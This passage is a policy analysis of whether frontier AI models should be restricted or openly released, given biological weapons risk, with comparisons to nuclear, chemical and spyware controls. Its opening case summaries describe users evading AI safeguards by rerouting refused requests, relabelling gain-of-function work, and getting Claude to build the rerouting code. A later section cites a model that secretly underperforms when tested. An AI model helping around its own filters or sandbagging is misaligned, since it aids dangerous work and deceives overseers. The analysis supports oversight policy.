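In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread or evade immunity. Such gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, can help people develop vaccines but can also make a disease more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, although the work was to take place at a military institute.

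Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to another company's model. Anthropic closed the accounts and alerted other developers and government authorities. Within days the operator was back, and then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had described the task as reducing excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit the chikungunya team's later research documents, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function. The filters that had stopped the original request did not stop this later help, and the research continued.

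Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The plan included making strains with greater pandemic potential, and the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from the company's weakest class. Anthropic thinks these models provided mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis, and that the project was at a very early stage.

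In the third case, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, for a state-linked laboratory that studies orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox and mpox. The filters did not block the work because its stated aim was to learn how to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

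The last two cases were state-supported projects involving toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing variants of them, and said the aim was to find new painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the molecules could also serve as a starting point for paralysing agents. The other researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins and told it to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic does not say which models these two used. Its filters let most of the work through by design. They were meant to keep novices from making known weapons capable of mass casualties, whereas these compounds were new and do not spread from person to person.

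Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse.

### What the cases show about closed access

Outside experts were cautious about reading these cases as evidence of weapons programmes. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that the pathogens occur naturally and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The US military studies infectious diseases too. To judge whether a project was part of a weapons programme, he would want to know about its funding, the researchers' publications and the institution's other work. He said secrecy can be a sign of such a programme, but the scientists may simply have wanted the best tools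 available.

The innocent explanation probably fits most of these users, because most of the 35 research efforts were ordinary science. It fits the vague progress reports less well, though scientists also hide details from competitors. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's reading of the cases without the names it withheld, and Anthropic can describe only the misuse it found. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells vetted access to its models.

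Even so, keeping weights private had two advantages in these cases. Anthropic could see the work, and in the bird flu case it kept the researcher away from its better models. If Anthropic had published the weights of its strongest model, the same researcher could have used it in private, without the filters.

But determined institutions still gained access, and when one company refused them, they went to another. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say which model received the chikungunya requests or whether it answered them. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) call exploiting differences in what models refuse "safeguard arbitrage", and they want developers to agree on a common minimum standard. Without one, a determined user who is refused can switch to the best model that will answer, and loses only the difference in capability between the two. Since open models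 trail closed ones by a few months, that difference may be small.

Some users of closed models also run private ones. Anthropic found a researcher linked to the Chinese military who was building software to help suppress air defences and ran a separate model on an internal network alongside Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance system that ran on local models. Closing the consultant's account did not affect the finished system. Neither project involved biology, but a laboratory could combine models in the same way.

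### Why filters cannot read intent

A filter is usually a smaller AI model that scans questions and answers and flags certain subjects. It can detect the subject of a question but can't tell why the user is asking. For example, the orthopoxvirus application could have been identical whether the applicant wanted a vaccine or a weapon.

Developers can easily block a user who states a wish to kill. Anthropic argues that users who do so are usually unsophisticated, because more capable ones know that developers are watching and present their work as ordinary research. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The New York Times that nobody was announcing a plan to "build a biological weapon to kill everybody". Scientists working on a weapon may not know the purpose of their research themselves, as many in the Soviet Biopreparat programme did not.

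Harmful requests are also very rare. Suppose one dual-use question in a million came from someone planning an attack, and a filter could somehow identify intent correctly 99 per cent of the time. It would still wrongly flag about 10,000 innocent questions for every harmful one it caught. Real filters avoid this problem by screening for subject instead of intent, so they block everyone who asks about a restricted subject.

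Anthropic chose that approach for Fable 5. The filters still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology after the company loosened them in August, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Such broad rules might have stopped much of the work in the five cases, but they also stop researchers developing treatments. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some people doing beneficial research.

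### How trusted access works

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that trusted access programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". Anthropic and OpenAI now run such programmes for biologists.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 | GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model, and general models with fewer restrictions |
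| Who can apply | Life scientists, with a separate route for security teams | Organisations doing legitimate biological research |
| Who decides | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Oversight | Anthropic keeps records for 30 days by default | The customer must name someone to oversee access and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours |

OpenAI's published terms are the more detailed. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the general models, requires applicants to prove who they are, where they work and that they may apply on their organisation's behalf. Their research must fit the organisation's mission, and they may use the model only for approved purposes. The organisation must also review who has access, run background checks "where appropriate", and give staff a way to report misconduct.

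OpenAI also requires organisations using GPT-Rosalind to do research with a clear public benefit in a secure, well-managed setting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the early customers. The programme began in April with organisations in the United States and opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. A separate scheme, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, serves vetted developers of defences against biological threats and their government partners.

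These programmes check applicants' institutions more closely than their intentions. Several scientists in Anthropic's five cases would have looked like good applicants because they had credible employers, formal research projects and, in the orthopoxvirus case, access to high-containment laboratories. A programme would have rejected most of them because of their country or a military connection, but it might well admit a similar laboratory in an approved country that proposed the same research.

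The developer also relies on each customer to know its own staff. OpenAI can suspend an organisation that breaks its promises and make it pay for claims by third parties. That gives a drug company a strong reason to supervise its employees, but is unlikely to deter an employee who has already decided to kill people. An employer may also have no reason for suspicion, as the FBI's account of the 2001 anthrax letters suggests.

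Records help only if someone can read them and they last long enough. The chikungunya platform reached Claude partly through a service that kept no record of what users wrote. Anthropic's default for Mythos 5.2 is stricter, but it would ordinarily keep only the most recent month of records from a year-long project. The company plans to offer a system that monitors records stored on the customer's own computers. This would help firms with confidential research, though an insider might find it easier to interfere with records held by their employer.

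Gounder notes that no US law required Anthropic to build the filter that caught the chikungunya request or to publish the cases. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says the public needs to know that the most powerful models are being reviewed for national security risks. Until governments set common rules, each company can decide how strict to be, and it earns money from the customers it approves.

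Anthropic has also moved towards identity checks for consumers. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, the revised policy does not cover business customers or those who connect their own software to Claude. The operator of the chikungunya platform used consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through business partners. Checks on consumers alone would have blocked only the operator's subscriptions.

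### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets much the same access as open release would give, but defenders do not get the model. If the thief publishes the weights, everyone gets a model that its developer may never have prepared for release, for example by filtering dangerous biology out of its training data.

The clearest examples of leaked weights are a few years old. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. In both cases the developer had given the weights to people outside the company.

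Anthropic and OpenAI let approved biologists use a model through an account, so those biologists have no weights to leak. Stealing the weights would require breaking into the developer or a company that hosts its models, or getting help from someone who works there. The size of the files offers little protection, since Anthropic reports that one group of criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. Leading developers should be harder to steal from than most companies, but they must also defend against foreign intelligence services.

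Staff are a risk as well. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. He took technical documents rather than weights, but he copied files for about a year, which suggests that a trusted employee can take a lot before anyone notices.

### Copying a model through its answers

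A rival can also reproduce part of a model's ability without getting its weights. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers to many questions and train another model to imitate them. Companies often distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to rivals doing it secretly, through fake accounts.

Recent evidence is much stronger for copying than for theft. Since February 2026, Anthropic has detected copying campaigns by seven laboratories in China. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot, the company behind the open Kimi models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and The Next Web reports that Beijing has rejected similar accusations from US intelligence agencies.

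If Anthropic is right, distillation can make a closed model's abilities openly available, because some of the companies doing it publish their models' weights. A student model trained on a closed model's answers does not inherit the closed model's safeguards. In its own research, Anthropic also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biology even when the copied answers contained little about the subject, because the student can combine the general reasoning it learns with the biology it already knows. Distillation still captures less of a model than stealing its weights would, since a student learns only from the answers it has seen and may be too small to match the original.

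Restricted access makes copying harder. If 10,000 approved users each asked 50 questions a day (invented figures), they would ask about 46 million questions in three months. A campaign the size of Alibaba's would involve more than three times that many, so it would be obvious. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the public. But a smaller campaign might escape notice, and Anthropic says that fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected can bring significant gains.

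Closed access offers weaker protection when the developer also sells a filtered version of the same model to everyone. The public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, so a rival could copy much of Mythos's reasoning by asking Fable about mathematics or programming. Biology filters would hide the most dangerous answers but would not prevent this copying. The developer would have to withhold the whole model from the public to keep its general abilities within a small group.

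### Insiders and stolen accounts

An approved user can misuse a restricted model without stealing its weights. They can ask for help with a private project among their normal questions, or pass the answers to someone else. An outsider could also steal an approved user's login. In one of Anthropic's cybercrime cases, an attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen account can be closed once the developer notices the theft, but by then the thief may have enough help to continue without the model.

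The absence of earlier attacks gives a rough upper limit on the danger from approved users. The limit derived earlier from Sharkey's estimate is one attacker a year for every 67,000 capable people. At that rate, a programme with 10,000 equally capable users would produce at most 0.15 attacks a year, or about one every seven years. The true figure could be close to zero, and some of these users might attack even without AI. Montague's estimate of the number of capable people is much lower, which raises the limit to about 24 attacks a year, too high to be informative.

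### What carries over to restricted access

Most of the disguises in the five cases would not work against a programme that truly restricted access. A new account under a false name would not get access, and a reseller could serve a dozen strangers only if an approved organisation helped it or lost control of its logins. With fewer customers, the developer could also check each one more closely and call the institution when something seemed wrong.

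However, monitoring becomes harder in one respect, because detailed questions about viruses that may be a warning sign from an anonymous account are expected from a vetted virologist. The developer would have to notice that the work had drifted from the approved project, which requires knowing the project well. Approved users are also better than the public at turning a model's advice into laboratory results, so each failure of vetting could do more harm.

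Restricted access would therefore keep out most outsiders and hinder excluded states, but it offers much less protection against people who have access. A developer can monitor and ban customers who run the model on its computers, but not a government that runs its own copy. A government with legal authority over the developer may also be able to decide what the company monitors.

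## Would sole access make states or small elites more likely to use biological weapons?

By the inclusion argument, restricting a model can cause more attacks than open release only if the restriction weakens defences or changes how people behave. The argument that elite access is more dangerous is mainly about behaviour. A state or company with sole control of a powerful model might be able to hide a weapons programme better, run it with fewer people and protect itself from the disease it released. Rivals without the model might start their own programmes out of fear.

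Nobody has tested these claims, because no government or company has kept a model far ahead of everyone else's for long. The history of weapons programmes supports parts of the case, and the rest relies on argument alone. The case applies most strongly to sole access, in which one government or company controls the best model. It applies less strongly to restricted access, which would usually include several governments, companies and vetted institutions that could watch one another.

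### The argument from concentration

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, opposes restricting open models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can break into them or misuse them, and because they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They say that depending on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology with a handful of providers. They also argue that public weights would let many more researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

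The letter does not mention biological weapons. Most of it concerns competition, cost and American leadership. Its main security example is cyberattacks, where the signers say defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. It compares open weights with closed models in general, many of which are sold to the public. It supports one premise of the case against elite access, that outsiders cannot properly check a closed model, but it does not address what governments or companies would do if they controlled the best models.

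The signers concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered copies are hard to trace or reverse. Many of them also have money at stake. In Fortune, Shepard (2026) points out that open models could spread AI around the world and so increase chip sales for firms like Nvidia. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence for the argument, though the signers' financial interests don't make it wrong.

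### What outsiders cannot check

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop the worry about concentration much further by considering future AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Such systems would be far more capable than the models available when they wrote in April 2025. A chief executive or head of state could demand exclusive use of such a system on security grounds and hide how capable it was. At the time, companies had no duty to tell the public about the capabilities of models they used only internally. Davidson and colleagues add that a model secretly loyal to its owner could deliberately perform badly when outsiders tested it.

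In biology, this kind of secrecy would leave other governments unsure what a rival could now make and how small a laboratory it would need, so they would not know what signs to look for or which vaccines to prepare. Open release would remove much of this uncertainty, because every health ministry could test the model itself.

But although intelligence agencies could test an openly released model to learn more about what it can do, the tests would reveal little about what any particular state was doing with it.

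Sole access could even make an attacker easier to identify. If an epidemic came from an agent that only three states had the means to design, investigators would start with three suspects, whereas after open release they might have dozens. An attacker could avoid this disadvantage by using a natural pathogen, or one that many laboratories could make.

Recent poisonings suggest that a state may accept a high risk of exposure to kill one person. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the nerve agent Novichok, which attackers used against a former Russian spy in England in 2018, and over the poisoning of Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Britain classed both poisonings as chemical attacks. If Britain's account is right, Russia carried out the second after Western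 governments publicly blamed it for the first. If states already carry out small attacks without AI, sole access to it could not add much impunity for them.

### Replacing people who might refuse or talk

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and technicians, who can disobey or leak. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace these people with systems that obey only the leader. A small group could then develop weapons without employing potential whistleblowers. Their detailed scenarios involve robots, drones and hacking, so applying the argument to disease requires a further inference.

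A biological weapons programme run mostly by machines would employ fewer people who could defect and reveal it. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet programme largely from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, one of its most senior officials, moved to the United States in 1992.

Machines can already do parts of the work. Chan and colleagues describe a research system in which AI agents and a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people do by hand. However, they found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments confirmed that it worked. So there is evidence that machines can replace people at particular tasks, but it is still an extrapolation to say they could replace a whole weapons staff.

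How much secrecy a smaller staff would buy depends on how often people talk. If each employee has the same small chance of exposing the programme in a given year, the chance that it stays secret is:

e^(−staff × years × yearly chance that one employee exposes it)

If the Soviet programme employed 30,000 people for the roughly 15 years between the creation of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection, it had one major defector in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a programme of 1,000 people would have a 98 per cent chance of staying secret for ten years, and one of 50 would have a 99.9 per cent chance, so using AI to replace the other 950 people would hardly affect secrecy. It would matter much more if one employee in 10,000 exposed the programme each year, because the chances would then be 37 per cent with 1,000 people and 95 per cent with 50.

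The lower rate comes from a police state where few people could leave and many staff did not know what their work was for. People can talk more easily in a democracy or a private company, so AI would remove a more important check there. But most past programmes had fewer than 100 staff, so AI would have added little to their secrecy.

Refusals by scientists have done less than leaks to constrain biological weapons programmes. Japan, the Soviet Union and South Africa all found enough scientists who were willing to take part or did not know the purpose of their work. Some scientists may have refused, but the programmes continued without them.

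A state could also replace its staff with an open model, if one were good enough. Open release would make that model available to every interested government, and its developer could not monitor how they used it or refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues suggest configuring AI systems to alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. A similar alarm could cover biological weapons, but anyone running a private copy of an open model could remove it. The concern that AI could replace human collaborators therefore counts against restriction only to the extent that the restricted model is much better than the open ones.

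### A private vaccine

An epidemic may infect the people who start it, which gives them a reason not to, but sole access to a vaccine could weaken that restraint. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which governments attack robotics companies during a global uprising. One company secretly develops a biological weapon and a vaccine for its own staff. It releases the weapon and tries to trade the vaccine for its employees' safety, but the bargaining fails and most of humanity dies.

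The story illustrates a possible motive but provides no evidence about how likely it is. The company uses public information about weapons, and its robots and private vaccine set it apart. Wider access to dangerous knowledge would therefore not have prevented the attack, although wider access to the means of making vaccines might have.

A state would find it hard to protect its whole population from a biological weapon it used. If a country of 50 million people secretly vaccinated everyone with a vaccine that was 95 per cent effective, 2.5 million people would still be unprotected, and the government would have to explain the injections. A ruling group that protected only 5,000 people with the same vaccine would leave 250 of them at risk and could keep the vaccinations secret much more easily. Private protection is therefore more useful to a small elite than to a government that cares about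 its population.

A small elite would still depend on the farmers, engineers and doctors it had left unprotected, at least until machines could do their work. Its vaccine might also fail. Developers normally need large trials to learn how well a vaccine works, and a circulating virus can mutate until the vaccine no longer protects against it. An AI model might improve the design, but the elite still could not be certain that the vaccine would work against a disease that had never spread through a population.

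Japan's biological attacks in China reportedly made thousands of its own soldiers ill, which is some evidence that biological weapons endanger the attacker. But there is no evidence that having a vaccine that others lacked has ever led a state to attack. The danger to the attacker is also much smaller with toxins, which an assassin can use without a vaccine, and with diseases such as anthrax that rarely spread from person to person.

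Open release would shorten the attacker's advantage by letting other countries use the same model to design a vaccine once an outbreak began. Trials and manufacturing would still take time, so an attacker who had prepared in advance would be ahead for months under either policy.

### Rivals who are shut out

Fear of other states' weapons is the historically best-supported reason to expect more programmes. Britain and the United States began their Second World War programmes partly because they feared Germany's, which turned out to be much smaller than they believed. Soviet leaders seem to have doubted that the United States had really ended its programme in 1969, which gave them a reason to continue their own.

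Governments would probably be just as suspicious of a powerful model they could not examine. Evidence about biological research is often ambiguous, and it can sound more alarming when repeated. Citing a U.S. State Department report, the Washington Times (2025) wrote that China's military was using AI in biological and toxin research with potential military uses. The State Department had judged only that China probably could do this. A defence ministry that assumes the worst about its rivals could also mistake a probable capability for actual use.

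Members of the Biological Weapons Convention already argue over access to technology. At talks in August 2026, some governments wanted easier access to materials, technology and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others defended their right to refuse transfers that might contribute to weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). If a small group kept the best medical AI for itself, this argument would get worse, because excluded countries might think they were being denied cures as well as weapons.

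None of this shows that exclusion from an AI model would lead a state to develop biological weapons. An excluded state would have more obvious responses, such as building its own model, stealing one, training a copy on another model's answers, or relying on nuclear and conventional forces. It could also still use open language models, which are only months behind closed ones in general ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most biological AI tools have open weights.

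Many states that worry their neighbours had relevant expertise before AI. North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s, according to the US assessment in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). Restricting a model might give the government another reason to keep its programme, but could not have caused it to start one.

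Open release could also frighten governments. Each would know that all its enemies had the model, including some that could not have built one. Governments would fear the number of possible attackers more than a secret advantage. No study compares how states would react to sole access and to open release.

### Deterrence and the Convention

Fear of retaliation was probably one reason Iraq never used its biological weapons. This kind of deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and hit back, and neither ability depends directly on access to AI. A nuclear-armed state that lacked the best model could still threaten to retaliate for a deliberate epidemic.

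Deterrence would weaken if AI gave one state such a large military lead that it no longer feared any response. Davidson and colleagues think very rapid AI progress could give a single country such a lead. But a state that far ahead should also have drones, robots and cyberweapons, which it could aim at its enemies and switch off afterwards. It would have little reason to choose a contagious disease unless it wanted to hide its responsibility or kill indiscriminately.

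The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of these weapons. It has 190 member states, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict. SIPRI also lists supporting measures, including the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits use in war, and a United Nations procedure for investigating alleged attacks. With so many members, a government that openly used a disease as a weapon could expect condemnation even from countries it had not attacked.

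The treaty is much weaker against secret work. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing it. On 7 December 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates in Geneva that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The delegates' working group has spent four years preparing proposals for a 2027 review conference. Its final report had to cover verification, among other subjects, but after its August session it had only five negotiating days left.

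AI might eventually help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In September 2025 President Trump promised the United Nations "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged governments to use the political opening instead of analysing the proposal's details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was more sceptical, citing more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help members collect, compare and interpret information, but could not impose inspections they had not agreed to.

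Sole access would also work poorly for a verification system, because Russia or China would have little reason to trust findings from a model that only the United States could examine. Publishing that model's weights could help, provided the model did not contain dangerous biological knowledge. This is a good reason to release that specialised tool, but it gives much less support for releasing every advanced model.

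### From programmes to attacks

A state can develop a biological weapon without stockpiling it, and stockpile it without using it. Sole access may affect each of these differently.

| | Possible effect of sole access | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developing | More programmes, as excluded states react and smaller teams become practical | History supports the role of fear; the effect of AI is argument |
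| Stockpiling | Unclear, since a state able to produce an agent quickly may store less | Argument alone |
| Accidental release | More accidents if more laboratories work in secret | The 1979 Sverdlovsk accident shows the danger; the effect of AI is argument |
| Deliberate use | More use if leaders feel safe from disease and punishment | Mostly argument; past restraint suggests a small effect |

Smaller stockpiles would leave less material to steal or spill, but they would also leave less for inspectors to find. Even a government that started a programme purely out of fear, with no intention of attacking, could have an accident. Secrecy can make the consequences worse, as the Soviet cover-up at Sverdlovsk did. These effects could also occur after open release if more states used the model to start programmes.

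The historical record allows a rough estimate of how many extra state programmes would make restriction deadlier than open release. About one programme in 24 has led to large-scale use. If Japan's programme killed 50,000 people, the average is about 2,000 deaths per programme. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, a powerful AI system adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. If restriction prevented all of them, it would have to cause about six new state programmes a year to cancel the benefit. Since 1900, states have started only about one every five years.

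The result changes if a modern state attack would kill a million people. Each additional programme would then add about 42,000 expected deaths, so one every three and a half years would be enough to offset the deaths that restriction prevents. With the lower estimates from Righetti's reviewers, one every seven years would be enough. Even fewer would be needed if restriction prevented only some of the attacks by individuals, which would be the case while people could download similar open models.

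These figures are very uncertain because they rely on a single case of large-scale use. With one case in 24 programmes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that lead to such use runs from 0.1 to 21 per cent. Newer programmes might also be less likely to lead to mass killing, since many have focused on assassination. But the calculation shows that a moderate increase in the number of programmes could be enough to make the case against elite access if each had even a small chance of ending in a very deadly attack, without leaders becoming much more willing to start a pandemic.

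### One holder or several?

Davidson and colleagues, who make the most detailed argument against exclusive access, say that full publication would do the most to prevent a small group from gaining it, but that some capabilities, such as military research, are too dangerous to make public. They would share these capabilities with several trusted bodies, including auditors, government AI safety institutes, and both the executive and the legislature, and have more than one of them monitor use. They also accept that a single central project could reduce some other risks, for instance by making it harder for foreign states to steal a model.

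Sharing of this kind would address several of the dangers without giving the model to outsiders. Auditors could check what the model can do, more people could report misuse, and vaccine developers in several countries could prepare defences. But each additional holder would create another opportunity for theft or insider misuse, so a wider group would need better security.

A scheme shared among American agencies and allied institutes might restrain a US president, but it would do less to reassure China and Russia unless they were members. Even allies may not be able to count on access, because the US order of June 2026 applied to all foreign nationals.

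## What do other dual-use technologies show about restriction and release?

Governments have restricted access to other dangerous technologies for decades. Nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, commercial spyware, government hacking tools and published research on dangerous viruses offer evidence about who misuses a technology, how often, and what harm results. That evidence mostly concerns restricted access and open release, since none of the five closely resembles closed public access.

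### Nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. No private group is known to have built a nuclear bomb. Only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, and its attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year.

Secrecy about how nuclear bombs work did little to limit their spread. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American project, gave the design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. In 1964 Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design a bomb from public information alone. They had a credible design within three years. In 1979 the US government won a court order to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from explaining how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped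 the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

Controls on materials worked much better. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either one takes a large, expensive plant, and inspectors can measure both materials. *Propaganda or Science* uses this example to argue that governments can control refined uranium instead of censoring every textbook on atomic physics. The controls have sometimes failed. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch company, took designs for enrichment equipment back to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But his customers were governments, and they still had to build the plants.

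The only use of nuclear weapons in war came when only one state had them and no enemy could retaliate in kind. This somewhat supports the argument that exclusive control makes attacks more likely. But the United States kept its monopoly for another four years without using the bomb again, and a single decision made during a world war is weak evidence of how often other monopolists would attack.

### Chemical weapons

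States have killed far more people with chemical weapons than private groups have. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed up to 5,000 people. Syria's civil war is the best recent comparison, because both the government and a private armed group, Islamic State, used chemical weapons there.

According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights' *SNHR Welcomes the Outcome of the Fifth Report* (2026), the government of Bashar al-Assad carried out 217 chemical attacks between December 2012 and February 2024, killing 1,514 people and injuring 11,080. Islamic State carried out five, which injured 132 people and killed nobody. Schneider and Lütkefend's *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare* (2020) examined 519 reported attacks and found 349 credible, well above the Network's count. But the Global Public Policy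 Institute's *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), an earlier stage of the same research, attributed about 98 per cent of attacks to the government, the same share as in the Network's figures.

Aum Shinrikyo carried out the deadliest chemical attacks by a private group in peacetime. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, lists 8 deaths in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 in Tokyo in 1995. A fourteenth Tokyo victim died in 2020 after 25 years of severe illness. The two attacks injured about 6,000 people, more than half as many as the Syrian government injured in 217 chemical attacks.

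| | Attacks | Deaths | Average deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian government, 2012–2024 | 217 | 1,514 | 7 |
| Islamic State in Syria, 2013–2024 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, sarin attacks, 1994–1995 | 2 | 22 | 11 |

The Syrian government therefore killed about 69 times as many people as Aum, even though its average attack killed fewer. One reason is that an army could keep attacking for years, while the police broke up Aum's leadership within months of the Tokyo attack. The other is that the government killed many of its victims on a single day in August 2013, when it fired sarin into Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. *Syria marks 13th anniversary of Ghouta chemical massacre, renews justice pledge* (Alzuhairi, 2026) puts the deaths there at 1,144. If that figure is compatible with the Network's total, the government's other attacks killed fewer than two people each on average.

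Aum was also a very unusual outsider. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* describes a cult with about 50,000 members and more than $1 billion in assets, which it used to employ chemists and build a secret production plant. Few private groups have had comparable resources, and none has caused as many casualties with a nerve agent since 1995.

Restriction only partly worked in Syria. After the Ghouta attack, the government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes and gave up its declared stockpile, which other countries had destroyed by August 2014. Yet about 90 per cent of the attacks that Schneider and Lütkefend confirmed took place after Ghouta. Most involved chlorine, which the treaty does not restrict as a substance because industry and water treatment need it. Chlorine is much less lethal than sarin, and medical workers counted 188 deaths from it. Removing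 most of the sarin may well have saved many lives, but it did not stop the government from using chemical weapons.

Syria also hid some of its banned weapons for more than a decade, even though it belonged to the treaty and inspectors were looking for them. In 2013, it told inspectors that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations. In May 2026, after a new government let inspectors search freely, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press (2026). Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta (UN Geneva, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September, inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first destruction they had confirmed since 2014 (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*).

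### Spyware sold to governments

Commercial spyware is the closest of the five to a trusted access programme for governments. Private companies make it, choose their customers and say they refuse everyone else. NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus, says it sells only to government intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. Once spyware is on a phone, the operator can read messages and documents and turn on the camera and microphone.

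Many of those customers have used it against journalists and political opponents. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) describes targets in Greece, Spain, Poland, Hungary and Italy. Krzysztof Brejza was running the Polish opposition's election campaign when Pegasus infected his phone. He says the operators took 85,000 messages and that national television broadcast altered versions of them. Governments sometimes defend the surveillance. In Italy, a parliamentary committee found that the monitoring of three activists was lawful, which the activists dispute.

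Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* that someone used the spyware at least 226 times against staff of El Faro, a news outlet in El Salvador, between June 2020 and November 2021, or about once every two and a half days. Nobody can calculate what share of customers misuse the software, because the companies keep their customer lists secret and many victims never learn they were targeted.

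Cases have continued in 2026. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, who supports Serbia's student protests. Starks's *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (2026) reports that a Serbian rights group called the surveillance the country's largest wave of spyware so far. In October the Committee to Protect Journalists called for an investigation into reports that spyware delivered through online adverts had targeted at least 45 devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera (*Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting*, 2026).

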